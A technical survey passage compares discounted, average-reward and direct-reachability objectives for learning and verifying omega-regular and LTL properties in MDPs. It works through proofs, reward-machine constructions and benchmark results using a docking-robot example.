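A run that stays safe for exactly k steps collects 1 − γ, then γ(1 − γ), and so on, for a total of 1 − γᵏ, and a run that stays safe forever gets 1. The best value one player can guarantee for reaching a set is 1 minus the best value the other player can guarantee for avoiding it.

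In the ordinary mu-calculus, a formula must specify whether it refers to the least or the greatest solution of its equation. When every step is discounted by a factor below 1, the operator is a contraction, so the equation has only one solution, which is both the least and the greatest.

These equations describe discounted games in another notation. The one for safety is Shapley's equation with a reward of 1 − γ for every safe step before the first fault. In de Alfaro's example, two players each choose a bit at the same time. The first player reaches the goal if the bits match, and they choose again if the bits differ. The first player should toss a coin, so the discounted value x satisfies x = γ(1/2 + x/2), which gives x = γ/(2 − γ), or about 0.98 for γ = 0.99. The undiscounted probability of reaching the goal is 1.

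"Infinitely often" needs two discount factors, α for steps away from the dock and β for steps at the dock:

v(s) = (1 − β) + β pre(v)(s) at the dock, and v(s) = α pre(v)(s) elsewhere.

This is the same equation that Bozkurt and colleagues later used for learning, with α as their γ and β as their γ_B. For the earlier loop that accepts once every ten steps, the value becomes 1 for every β if α tends to 1 first, but becomes 0 if β tends to 1 first. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that, in general, letting α tend to 1 before β gives the best probability of GF dock, and the opposite order gives the best probability of FG dock.

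The two positions therefore share the same equation, but in the first only the limit matters and any fixed α and β are approximations, whereas in the second α and β are part of the requirement. The engineer then has to choose among several reasonable ways to discount "infinitely often". De Alfaro mentions the time until the first visit, the number of visits and the time until the second visit as possible criteria.

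De Alfaro and colleagues define a formula's meaning by its value on a single run, where pre(x) is the value of x one step later. For a class of formulas that includes all the equations above, solving the equation on the game gives the highest expected run value that the player can guarantee. The same formula therefore specifies the property and serves as the algorithm for computing this value.

### How far a wrong model can move the value

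The robustness claim has a short proof for discounted reachability. Suppose that the true model and the verifier's model have the same states, actions and target, and that for every state and action, the total-variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most e. This means that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most e. Let V and V′ be the best discounted values in the two models, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state.

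At the target, both values are 1. In any other state, for each action,

|Σ P V − Σ P′ V′| ≤ |Σ (P − P′) V| + |Σ P′ (V − V′)| ≤ e + D.

The first term is at most e because all values lie between 0 and 1. The second is an average of differences that are at most D. The rest goes as for Shapley's operator, so D ≤ γ(e + D), which gives

D ≤ γe / (1 − γ).

For e = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the value changes by at most 0.099. The bound is nearly sharp. If the target is unreachable in one model and each step reaches it with probability 0.001 in the other, the values are 0 and about 0.090.

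The proof also works with an opponent who minimises, and with a fixed finite-memory policy. A policy that is optimal in the wrong model is therefore within 2 × 0.099 of optimal in the true one. Unlike the results for undiscounted properties, this result does not require the model to have exactly the right transitions. A missing transition has little effect if its probability is small.

But the bound gets worse as γ approaches 1. With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.999, it is 0.999, which is useless for values between 0 and 1. A verifier who wants robustness must keep 1 − γ much larger than the error in the model, whereas the first position requires 1 − γ to be very small.

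Alur and colleagues (2023) show what happens without discounting, using a system that starts in a safe state and should stay there forever. At each step, the system takes either action 1, which leads to a failure state with probability p₁, or action 2, which does so with probability p₂. It should always take action 1 if p₁ = 0 and p₂ = δ, and always take action 2 if the two values are swapped.

No policy does well in both scenarios, however small δ is. While the system is safe, the policy's observations don't distinguish the scenarios. If it would take both actions infinitely often, it fails in both scenarios with probability 1. If it would take one of them only finitely often, it can survive only in the scenario where that action is the dangerous one. The two survival probabilities therefore sum to at most 1, so in one scenario the policy survives with probability at most 1/2, although the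 best policy there survives with probability 1.

The discounted value of staying safe for k steps is 1 − λᵏ, where λ is the discount factor of the property. A system that always takes the wrong action has the expected value

1 − λδ / (1 − λ(1 − δ)).

For λ = 0.99, this is 0.50 if δ = 0.01, 0.91 if δ = 0.001, and 0.9999 if δ is one in a million. The wrong action lowers the value much only if δ is large enough for a learner to notice it after a moderate number of trials. By the same formula, "always docked" has a discounted value of 0.9999 for the docked robot that breaks down once in a million steps, although the robot will certainly break down eventually.

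De Alfaro and colleagues extend the idea from one property to every property whose formula has discount factors no greater than a given bound. They define a distance between two states that equals the largest difference between the states' values for any such property. If a real state and its counterpart in the model are 0.05 apart, the value of each of these properties differs by at most 0.05 between them.

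### Discounted LTL

Few engineers write requirements as fixpoint equations. *Discounting in LTL*, by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, adds discounting to LTL instead. The logic has a discounted "until" operator for each function in a chosen set of discounting functions, which decrease strictly from step to step and tend to 0, as λⁱ (with 0 < λ < 1) and 1/(i + 1) do. A formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the maximum of two values, and "and" takes the minimum.

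Formulas can combine ordinary operators with discounted ones. For example, G(request → F_λ response) requires a prompt response to every request, and because G is ordinary, later requests count as much as earlier ones.

For a system without probabilities, a formula's value is its lowest value on any run. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman show how to decide whether this value reaches a given threshold. The threshold makes the problem finite, because discounted events that occur late enough cannot affect whether the value reaches it. With λ = 0.9, for example, F_λ dock is at least 0.5 exactly when the robot docks within six steps. Their algorithm builds a Büchi automaton from the formula and the threshold and combines it with the system as usual. With exponential discounting (λⁱ), the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some problems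 undecidable.

Alur and colleagues use a stricter variant for MDPs. Every temporal operator has an exponential discount below 1, including "next", and the value of a policy is the expected value of its runs. If ρᵢ is the run from position i onwards, the main operators are

- X_λ φ = λ times the value of φ on ρ₁,
- F_λ φ = the highest value of λⁱ φ(ρᵢ) over all i,
- G_λ φ = 1 − F_λ ¬φ,
- φ U_λ ψ = the highest value, over all i, of the minimum of λⁱ ψ(ρᵢ) and all λʲ φ(ρⱼ) with j < i.

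F_λ p is λⁿ if p first holds at position n, and G_λ p is 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at position n. F_λ G_λ p is the largest value of λⁿ(1 − λᵐ) over all unbroken blocks of p, where n is the position at which the block starts and m is the number of steps it lasts. G_λ F_λ p is 1 minus the same maximum taken over blocks without p. The table gives the values for λ = 0.9 on the five label sequences from the start, where d marks a step at the dock.

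| Label sequence | F_λ dock | G_λ dock | F_λ G_λ dock | G_λ F_λ dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d d d d d d … (always d) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| · · d d d d … (then always d) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| · d · d · d … (alternating for ever) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| d d · · · · … (then never d) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| · · · · · · … (never d) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows an advantage of discounting over a fixed deadline. Alur and colleagues note that on finite runs, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. Discounting still gives the alternating run very different values for the two formulas.

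Littman and colleagues proposed another variant, geometric LTL, to state learning objectives. Alur and colleagues object that its meaning is unclear when operators are nested. This is a serious problem for describing endless behaviour, since GF and FG both nest one operator inside another.

### Several discount factors can require endless memory

For ordinary LTL, some finite-memory policy is always optimal. With discounted LTL, a policy may have to trade off one part of a formula against another, which may require much more memory.

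Alur and colleagues start with G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which requires p to hold always and also to fail at some point. In their example, p holds in the first state, and the agent can move at any step to a state where p fails permanently. If it moves after k steps, the two parts of the formula have the values 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, and the whole formula has the smaller of the two. The best k makes both values about 1/2. For λ = 0.99 this is 69 steps, so the policy needs enough memory to count to 69. The required memory is finite but grows as λ approaches 1. In ordinary LTL, by contrast, the corresponding formula is a contradiction.

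With two discount factors, the count may have no limit. Suppose a robot waits for a charger, which becomes free with some fixed probability at each step. It then charges for as long as it likes and finally goes on patrol for ever. The requirement is

F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charging ∧ F_λ₂ patrol, with λ₁ < λ₂.

If the robot waits for k₀ steps and charges for k₁ steps, the value is the smaller of λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀+k₁). The first number grows with k₁ and the second shrinks, so the best k₁ lies within one step of where they are equal:

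k₁ = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) / log(1/λ₂).

With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the robot should charge for about 74 steps after waiting for one step, 127 after waiting for 10, and 948 after waiting for 100. The wait can be any length, so an optimal policy has to remember an arbitrarily large number, which means no finite-memory policy is optimal.

This matters little in practice, because a counter that stops at 100 gives almost the same value. Once the robot has waited for 100 steps, the value is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, whatever it does next.

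The exact problem is harder. In 2023, Alur and colleagues described it as an open question whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy for a known MDP when the formula has several discount factors, and no solution seems to have appeared since. Boker and Hefetz (2025) note in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* that earlier work on nondeterministic discounted-sum automata, a related model, had covered only a single discount factor.

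### Cutting the run short

Nearly optimal policies always exist because the value depends almost entirely on the beginning of the run. If two runs have the same labels from position 0 to position T, and λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, then the formula's values on the two runs differ by at most λ^(T+1).

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. A single label at position 0 has the same value on both runs, and "not", "or" and "and" cannot increase a difference. For F_λ φ, if i ≤ T, the parts of the runs from position i onwards agree for T − i further steps, so the values of φ there differ by at most λ^(T−i+1). Multiplying by the factor λⁱ gives λ^(T+1). If i > T, the factor λⁱ is already at most λ^(T+1). "Next" and "until" work in the same way.

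To get an error of at most ε, it is therefore enough to have

T ≥ log ε / log λ.

For ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, T = 459 steps are enough. The learner can expand the MDP into one that lasts T steps, records all labels so far, and gives a single reward at the end equal to the value of the finished label sequence. Alur and colleagues then apply a known PAC algorithm for fixed-horizon MDPs. This gives a PAC guarantee for every strictly discounted formula without knowledge of p_min. Plain LTL has no such guarantee.

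This proves that learning is possible but does not provide a practical method, because even with a single label there are 2⁴⁵⁹, or about 10¹³⁸, possible sequences of 459 steps.

### From a formula to a reward machine

Alur and colleagues give a better method for formulas whose operators all share the same discount factor λ. It turns any such formula into a finite reward machine whose discounted reward on each run, also with discount factor λ, equals the value of the formula.

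The simplest machines output 1 − λ at every step, which gives a discounted sum of 1 over an infinite run. The machine for a label p reads the first step, then outputs 1 − λ forever if p held and 0 forever otherwise. The machine for ¬φ outputs 1 − λ minus the output of the machine for φ at each step. The machine for X_λ φ outputs 0 at the first step and then starts the machine for φ.

"Or" is more difficult, because the total must equal the larger of two discounted sums and the machine does not yet know which will be larger. It runs the machines for both parts and keeps track of the lead

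ζ = (R₁ − R₂) / λⁿ,

where R₁ and R₂ are the discounted sums of the two machines after n steps. Suppose that they would now pay r₁ and r₂. The combined machine computes f = ζ + r₁ − r₂ and does the following:

1. If f ≥ 0, the first machine is ahead after this step, and the combined machine pays r₁ + min(0, ζ).
2. If f < 0, the second machine is ahead, and the combined machine pays r₂ − max(0, ζ).
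3. The new lead is f/λ.
4. If the lead reaches 1 or −1, the combined machine drops the one that is behind and follows the other from then on.

With these rewards, the combined sum always equals the larger of R₁ and R₂. The last rule is safe because neither machine's total reward from step n onwards can exceed λⁿ.

One example is the formula G_λ dock ∨ F_λ office with λ = 0.9. The robot is docked at steps 0 and 1, travels at step 2 and reaches the office at step 3.

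| Step | Machine for G_λ dock pays | Machine for F_λ office pays | Lead before the step | Combined machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.261 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.178 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.014 | 0.1 |

From step 6 onwards, the combined machine gives a reward of 0.1 for ever. The discounted total is 0.729, or 0.9³, which is the value of reaching the office at step 3. Staying docked for two steps has a value of only 0.19.

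The machine is finite even though the lead is a real number, because all rewards within any loop of a machine are the same, either 0 or 1 − λ. When both machines are in such loops, a lead of 0 either stays at 0 or starts to grow, and any other lead moves until it reaches 1 or −1, so the lead can take only finitely many values.

F_λ φ is the infinite disjunction of φ, X_λ φ, X_λ X_λ φ and so on. Its automaton starts a new copy of the automaton for φ at every step and drops copies that are too far behind to affect the result. "Until" requires two such constructions, one nested inside the other.

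With this machine, any standard algorithm for discounted rewards can find an optimal policy whose only memory is the machine's state. The same machine is correct for all transition probabilities because the goal is itself discounted. This is consistent with the theorem that no fixed discounted reward works for reachability in every environment, since that theorem concerns the undiscounted probability of reaching the target.

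The paper has no experiments, and the machines may be large. A lead of 1 − λ takes 22 steps to grow to 1 if λ = 0.9 and 459 steps if λ = 0.99, and each step needs its own state.

Some practical learners already optimise a discounted formula in simple cases. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains a single policy for many LTL tasks, discounts the rewards for accepting automaton states. For a formula like F_γ a, its objective equals the value of the discounted formula. The paper leaves open how the objective and this value are related in general.

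### What the number leaves out

The main objection to the second position is that a discounted value does not give the probability that the robot satisfies GF dock. A value of 0.5 for F_λ dock with λ = 0.99 could come from a robot that docks immediately in half of its runs and never docks in the rest, or from one that always docks after 69 steps.

Looking at the whole distribution of values instead of the average partly addresses this part of the objection. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) shows how to approximate, to any precision, the probability that the discounted sum of a finite Markov chain exceeds a threshold. Cutting runs short does not always work, because it cannot settle the runs whose sum is exactly at the threshold, so the algorithm computes the probability of those runs separately. A fixed finite-memory policy combined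 with a reward machine is such a chain, so for a rational discount factor the method also covers formulas with a single discount. Choosing the best policy for hitting a target sum exactly is harder. The paper gives an example in which an infinite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1 and every finite-memory policy with probability 0.

More seriously, the discounted value can rank runs in the wrong order. With λ = 0.9, a robot that is docked for 100 steps and then never again has the value 0.99997 for G_λ F_λ dock. A robot that arrives after two steps and stays forever has only 0.81, although it alone satisfies GF dock. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman make the related point that an earlier logic, which discounts every eventuality, cannot express traditional eventualities. The same is true of the strict variant.

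Raising λ corrects the order of these two runs, but a single discount factor close to 1 is not enough for some runs. Suppose the robot docks only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It docks infinitely often, yet for every λ close to 1, some gap between visits is early enough and long enough to keep the value below 0.8. With separate factors for G and F, the value tends to the right answer if the factor of F goes to 1 first, just as α must in the discounted mu-calculus. But the formula then has two discount factors, and no algorithm is known for exact synthesis in that case.

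Another way to avoid the wrong order is to leave G undiscounted, as Almagor, Boker and Kupferman allow. The value of G F_λ dock then depends on the longest wait in the run, however late it comes. This suits systems without randomness. But if a robot returns to the dock with probability 1/2 at each step, then with probability 1 the run contains arbitrarily long waits and the value is 0.

Defenders of discounting can reply that no finite observation distinguishes these runs. After 100 steps at the dock, nobody who only watches the robot can know whether it will ever dock again. De Alfaro explains this in terms of continuity. Discounted properties give similar values to runs that agree for a long time, while omega-regular properties in general do not.

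The reply is convincing for an agent that we can only test, but weaker when we know something about how the system works. If the dock has a mechanical latch that the robot cannot open, a verifier can prove FG dock from the model without observing the robot forever, so there is no reason to accept a weaker guarantee.

Choosing λ is the other difficulty. At one step per second, λ = 0.99 halves the weight of a fault every 69 seconds, so a fault an hour from now has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. That may be reasonable for a delay in docking, but not for an injury. For a fault to keep half its weight after a day, 1 − λ must be about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The robustness bound then guarantees an error below 0.01 only if the model's probabilities are accurate to within about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Ruling out a single transition of that probability with 95% confidence takes about 37 million trials of the same action in the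 same state.

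## Doing without discounting: average reward and direct reachability

The third position on discounting is that an objective for endless behaviour should concern the long run. The two main candidates are the long-run average reward per step and the undiscounted probability of reaching a target.

Suppose the docking robot gets a reward of 1 for every step at the dock and 0 for every other step. Going slow gives a long-run average of 1, because the finite number of steps before docking doesn't affect the average over an endless run. Going fast gives an expected average of 0.9. These averages equal the satisfaction probabilities. Going slow would still average 1 if it worked only once in a million attempts, whereas with discounting, γ would then have to exceed 0.99999988 for slow to score higher than fast.

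Kazemi and colleagues also argue against discounting when the policy is a neural network. With discounting, a policy's value depends on the starting state. If the learner can store any policy in a table, some policy is best from every starting state. A network of limited size may have to do worse from one state to do better from another, and then the best policy depends on how much weight each starting state gets. That weighting is arbitrary for an agent that starts once and runs forever. The best average reward, by contrast, is the same from every state if the agent can get from any state to any other.

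### Which properties an average can express

Alur and colleagues show that reachability and safety translate exactly into average rewards. For reachability, the reward machine emits 0 until it reads a target label and 1 at every step after that. A run that reaches the target averages 1, however late it arrives, and any other run averages 0, so the expected average is the probability of reaching the target. For safety, the machine emits 1 until the first fault and 0 afterwards. Both machines work for every MDP, whereas no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities.

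GF dock is harder. A reward for each visit measures how often the robot docks, but the formula only requires it to dock infinitely often. A machine with more memory does better. It could, for example, emit 1 as long as the robot has docked within the last 1,000 steps, so that a robot docking every ten steps averages 1. But if the best policy docks once every million steps, it averages only 0.001. A policy that stays at the dock forever with probability 0.01, and otherwise never docks, averages 0.01, so it scores higher even though it satisfies the formula with probability only 0.01.

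Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine that reads only labels fails in some MDP. The proof has three steps:

1. If the machine reads "dock" at every step, it ends up in a loop, and likewise if it never reads "dock". Every loop of the first kind must have a higher average than every loop of the second, since an MDP might offer the agent exactly these two futures. The machine has finitely many such loops, so there is a smallest difference ε > 0.
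2. In the part of the machine where runs end up, there is a dock-free loop to which the machine can return after reading "dock" once. An environment can go round this loop m times, dock once, return to the loop and repeat. For large enough m, the average is at most ε/2 above that of the dock-free loop.
3. This pattern satisfies GF dock but averages at least ε/2 less than permanent docking. Offer the agent a choice between the pattern for certain and permanent docking with a probability slightly below 1. The rewards favour permanent docking, although the pattern is the better choice for GF dock.

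The environment in this proof depends on the machine, because m has to be large compared with the machine's loops. Alur and colleagues therefore left open whether a designer who knows an environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities, could build a suitable machine for it.

### A machine for each environment

Le and colleagues answer yes in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They prove that a finite reward machine is enough, although a reward without memory is not always enough.

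A variant of the docking robot shows why memory matters. Going fast takes the robot to a permanent dock with probability p and otherwise breaks it. Going slow takes it to a waiting area. At each step there, with probability q, a signal sends the robot to a second dock, and the robot then returns to the waiting area.

If q = 0, slow violates GF dock, so the reward for a step of waiting must be lower than for a step at the permanent dock. If q is tiny but positive, slow satisfies GF dock with probability 1, but the robot spends nearly all its time waiting. With a fixed reward for each transition, slow then has a lower average reward than fast once p is close enough to 1.

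One bit of memory solves this example. The machine emits 0 in the waiting area until the first signal, and 1 at every step after it. A single signal proves that q is positive, so signals will keep coming with probability 1. More generally, a machine can record which transitions the run has taken. With probability 1, every action taken infinitely often in the same state eventually produces all its possible outcomes there, so the record becomes complete for those state-action pairs. But such a machine can be enormous, since ten states and two actions allow 200 transitions and therefore 2²⁰⁰ possible records.

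The product with such a machine usually has several regions that the agent cannot leave, such as "docked" and "broken", each with its own average reward. Standard convergence proofs for average-reward learning exclude this case. Le and colleagues prove convergence for it, which gives them a learner whose policies' probability of satisfying the property converges to the optimum for every omega-regular property.

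Their algorithm still uses discounting, since it solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ tending to 1. This works because in any finite MDP some policy is optimal for all γ above a threshold, and that policy also has the best average reward. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the convergence proof does not show when optimal policies appear, and that the method has no implementation.

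### Learning in one uninterrupted run

Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting, but only for absolute liveness properties in some environments. If a run satisfies an absolute liveness property, it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added to its beginning. F dock, GF dock and FG dock are absolute liveness properties. G dock is not, because adding one step outside the dock to the beginning of a run violates it.

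The 2022 version of this work requires the environment to be communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second. Under this assumption, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is always 0 or 1. The later version also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

The docking robot meets neither condition, because a broken robot stays broken and a docked one stays docked. This limit is to be expected for a learner that never resets, since the robot can find out how often going fast breaks it only by risking a breakdown, and it can learn nothing more after one. The method would apply if a docked robot could leave and someone repaired the robot after each breakdown.

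Even if the environment is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. In the automaton for FG p, for example, a premature jump leads to a dead end. Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that keep the product communicating by restarting the automaton. Absolute liveness helps because an absolutely live property still holds when a finite prefix is added, so finitely many restarts do no harm. But the rewards must not encourage infinitely many restarts, or the agent could jump, collect a reward, fail and restart forever.

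They learn with an existing algorithm called Differential Q-learning. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward along with the usual table. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes

δ = r − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and then increases Q(s, a) by αδ and r̄ by ηαδ, for a step size α and a constant η > 0. Subtracting r̄ keeps the values finite, which is otherwise the job of the discount factor.

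Using average reward also makes small differences between states easier to learn. With γ = 0.9999 and a reward of 1 per step at the dock, staying docked forever is worth 10,000 and being one step away is worth 9,999. A 1% error in a network's estimates is enough to hide this difference. In Differential Q-learning, the two values are 0 and −1, up to a common constant.

The estimate r̄ converges to the best average if the product is communicating, the values are unique up to a constant, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often without letting any pair fall arbitrarily far behind the others. Kazemi and colleagues report that their method reliably found optimal policies on a set of communicating MDPs, including some where earlier methods failed because there were no resets.

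They also treat problems with two objectives, where the agent should maximise an average reward among all policies that best satisfy the property. For example, if a delivery robot must satisfy GF dock but receives no reward at the dock, it can visit the dock more and more rarely. This satisfies the property without lowering its average reward, but requires unlimited memory.

### Guessing the smallest probability

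The other way to do without discounting is to directly maximise the probability of reaching a target. Palasamudram and colleagues build on algorithms that find nearly optimal policies when given p_min. Their learner is not given p_min, so it works in stages, using a guess for p_min in each. In stage k, it sets the guess, the permitted error of the policy, and the permitted probability that the stage fails to 2⁻ᵏ.

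For the docking robot, the guess first becomes low enough in stage 5, since 1/32 is less than 0.05. The permitted error is then also smaller than the gap of 0.1 between the slow and fast policies, so any policy within that error must be the slow one. From stage 5 onwards, each stage k returns the slow policy with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The probability that any of these stages fails is at most 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16.

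The same argument works for every finite MDP. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after the last failure the learner returns only optimal policies. If slow works once in a million attempts, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onward. The learner runs without identifying the stage at which the guess becomes low enough, so it cannot report having reached it.

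Each stage starts by simulating the environment and counting transitions. If an action has been tried n times, the learner takes the observed frequency of each outcome and subtracts a margin

c = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that estimate. The probability left over could belong to any outcome. The learner counts it as failure for a lower bound on the value and as success for an upper bound, and improves both bounds by value iteration.

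Suppose the robot has tried each action 10,000 times and seen each outcome exactly as often as expected. For δ = 0.01 the margin is about 0.016. The value of going fast is then between 0.884 and 0.916, and the value of always going slow is between 0.51 and 1, because small errors in the docking probability of slow change its value a lot. The algorithm picks the action with the highest upper bound, which is slow. The policy is therefore right long before the bounds on the best probability, 0.884 and 1, converge.

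The learner keeps spurious solutions out of the upper bound by merging the end components it detects and giving the value 0 to staying in one that contains no target. It uses the guess pₖ for p_min to decide whether it has found an end component. If an action could lead outside with probability at least pₖ, n attempts would all miss that exit with probability at most (1 − pₖ)ⁿ.

A bad guess does harm here. In stage 1 the guess is 1/2, so with a permitted error of 1%, the learner needs only seven failures in a row to conclude that slow never docks the robot. Those seven failures have a probability of 0.70, so the learner will probably reject slow. In stage 5 the learner needs 146 failures in a row, which have a probability of about 0.0006.

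Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the smallest possible gap between an optimal and a suboptimal policy. If D is the largest common denominator needed for the probabilities of any one action, the bound is

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|).

For the docking robot, with three states, two actions and D = 20, the bound is about 10⁻²¹, although the true gap is 0.1. Using the bound would place the decisive stage at 70 instead of 5.

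The proof's formula for the number of simulations is even more pessimistic. For the docking robot, it would require more than 10¹⁶⁰ samples of each action in stage 5. Palasamudram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this many. Their experiments use far fewer simulations and compensate with extra samples and a simpler test for loops. The convergence theorem does not cover this modified algorithm.

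### Q-learning with γ = 1

The staged method has to build a model of the environment. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026), where MEC stands for maximal end component, presents a model-free alternative called Quasar. Quasar uses the usual Q-learning update with γ = 1 and no intermediate rewards, and fixes the value at 1 in target states and at 0 in other terminal states.

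Undiscounted Q-learning failed in the earlier example where the agent can wait or gamble. Waiting forms an end component in that example. Chang and Bansal exclude such cases by assuming that no non-terminal state belongs to an end component, so every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1.

This assumption does the work of the discount factor. Let T(s) be the largest expected number of steps, over all policies, before a run from s reaches a terminal state. One step uses up one unit of this time, so for every action the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1, counting T as 0 in terminal states. Now suppose that the estimates in each state s′ are off by at most d × T(s′). After an exact update, the error in s is at most the average of d × T(s′), which is at most d × (T(s) − 1). Relative to T, every error therefore shrinks by a factor of

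1 − 1/max T

or better.

For the docking robot, always going slow takes longest, 20 steps on average, so the factor is 0.95. If going slow worked only once in a million attempts, the factor would be 0.999999. Learning would then take very long, but it would still converge to the right values, unlike learning with too low a discount factor.

In practice, each update uses one sampled next state instead of the exact average. With suitable step sizes, the sampling errors cancel out as long as the learner tries every action infinitely often. Chang and Bansal conclude that the estimates converge with probability 1, and that the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate eventually becomes and stays exactly optimal. The policy used for exploring does not become optimal, because it continues to act at random.

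Quasar stores one number for each state and action, plus a counter, whereas a full model needs one for each combination of state, action and next state. Most of those combinations are impossible in practice, which reduces the saving. Palasamudram and colleagues list 137,802 transitions for the largest benchmark, rabin.3, which has 45,636 state-action pairs.

### Nine benchmarks

Both groups tested their methods on the same nine models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection. Each run could take up to 36 hours. Palasamudram and colleagues found that the learned policies settled at their final success rate by stage 2 in the median case and by stage 7 on the slowest model, pacman. On the dining philosophers model, the bounds on the value began to narrow only around stage 16.

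Chang and Bansal instead measured when the start state's estimated value stayed within 0.01 of its true value. For the staged method, they used the midpoint between its two bounds as the estimate. Their Quasar figures are for a version that stores each episode and updates its steps in reverse order, so a success at the end affects the whole path at once. The table leaves out the dining philosophers.

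| Model | Best probability | Staged method: samples until the policy settles | Staged method: samples until the value is within 0.01 | Quasar: samples until the value is within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 55 | 28 million | 5 |
| ij.10 | 1 | 822,547 | not reached | 68 |
| consensus.2 | 1 | 397,467 | not reached | 100 |
| firewire | 1 | 3.4 million | not reached | 215 |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 453,868 | 930 million | 7 |
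| pacman | 0.551 | 10 million | not reached | 10,000 |
| csma | 0.5 | 569 million | not reached | 10 million |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 11,732 | not reached | 1 |

Much of Quasar's apparent speedup in the last two columns, which reaches a factor of millions on some models, comes from the measure. The staged method finds good policies long before its bounds tighten, but the midpoint of wide bounds is a poor estimate.

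Many of the models are also too easy to show whether the learner chooses good policies. Chang and Bansal use a theorem to explain Quasar's results on the models with a best probability of 1. The theorem applies when every reachable terminal state is a target. If that condition holds and there are no end components, every policy succeeds with probability 1, so the learner cannot choose a bad one. On zeroconf, the true value is about 0.00002, so an estimate of 0 is within 0.01 of it. Quasar's final error was as large as the value itself.

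Quasar needed far fewer samples on the remaining two models, pacman and csma, but Chang and Bansal had removed the end components from both beforehand, as they had for zeroconf.

The order of updates made a large difference. On firewire, where the target is at least 76 steps away, the version without reversed updates still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples. The convergence theorem covers both versions, so a proof that a learner converges in the limit is little evidence that it is usable.

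### Can one always remove the end components first?

Chang and Bansal call their assumption a building block rather than a restriction, because merging removes the end components from any MDP. This is correct for a planner, but a learner has to know which transitions are possible before it can merge end components.

After the action slow has failed a hundred times, a learner cannot tell whether it never works or works once in a million attempts. If it never works, merging the start state's end component correctly leaves fast as the only way out. If it occasionally works, there is no end component, and merging would throw away the best policy. To merge safely, the learner must therefore already know whether slow can ever work, which is the question that makes learning hard in the first place. Palasamudram and colleagues deal with this inside the algorithm by revising their guess for p_min.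 Chang and Bansal leave arbitrary MDPs to future work.

A general omega-regular property raises the same difficulty a second time, because its target is the set of accepting end components. A learner can avoid searching for them by using the random jump of Hahn and colleagues, but a safe jump probability again depends on the transition probabilities. End components without accepting transitions would also remain in the model.

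Quasar suits one realistic situation, where engineers know from the design which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If they know that slow sometimes docks the robot and that it then stays there permanently, they can set up the targets and merge end components correctly. Quasar then converges to slow for every positive success probability, and nobody has to choose γ or ζ or guess p_min.

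## What can be promised after finitely many samples

The staged learner of Palasamudram and colleagues converges to an optimal policy but gives no indication of when it has reached one. An engineer with a fixed training budget needs a PAC guarantee, which gives the required number of samples N in advance. N may depend only on the permitted error ε, the permitted failure probability δ, the property and the numbers of states and actions.

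Discounted LTL has a finite-sample guarantee because the value depends almost entirely on the beginning of a run. For ordinary LTL, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula has such a guarantee if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run are enough to determine whether the run satisfies it.

### Two worlds that look the same

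The proof uses two environments, in each of which a robot faces a good button and a bad button. The left button is good in one environment, and the right button is good in the other. Each press of the good button takes the robot to a dock with probability p, and each press of the bad button drops it into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can press again. It can't leave the dock or the pit. If the robot keeps pressing the good button, it reaches the dock with probability 1.

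No policy does well in both worlds. Whatever the robot presses, an exit eventually opens with probability 1. The button pressed at that moment is the good one in exactly one of the two worlds, so a policy's probabilities of docking in the two worlds add up to 1. So for any ε below 1/2, a policy within ε of optimal in one world is more than ε from optimal in the other. A policy that keeps learning after deployment does no better, because the first event that reveals the good button also leaves the robot with no further choice.

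The learner therefore has to find the good button during training. Until an exit has opened at least once, its samples look the same in both worlds, so in at least one of them it finds a good policy with probability at most 1/2. N samples show no opening with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that world the learner fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

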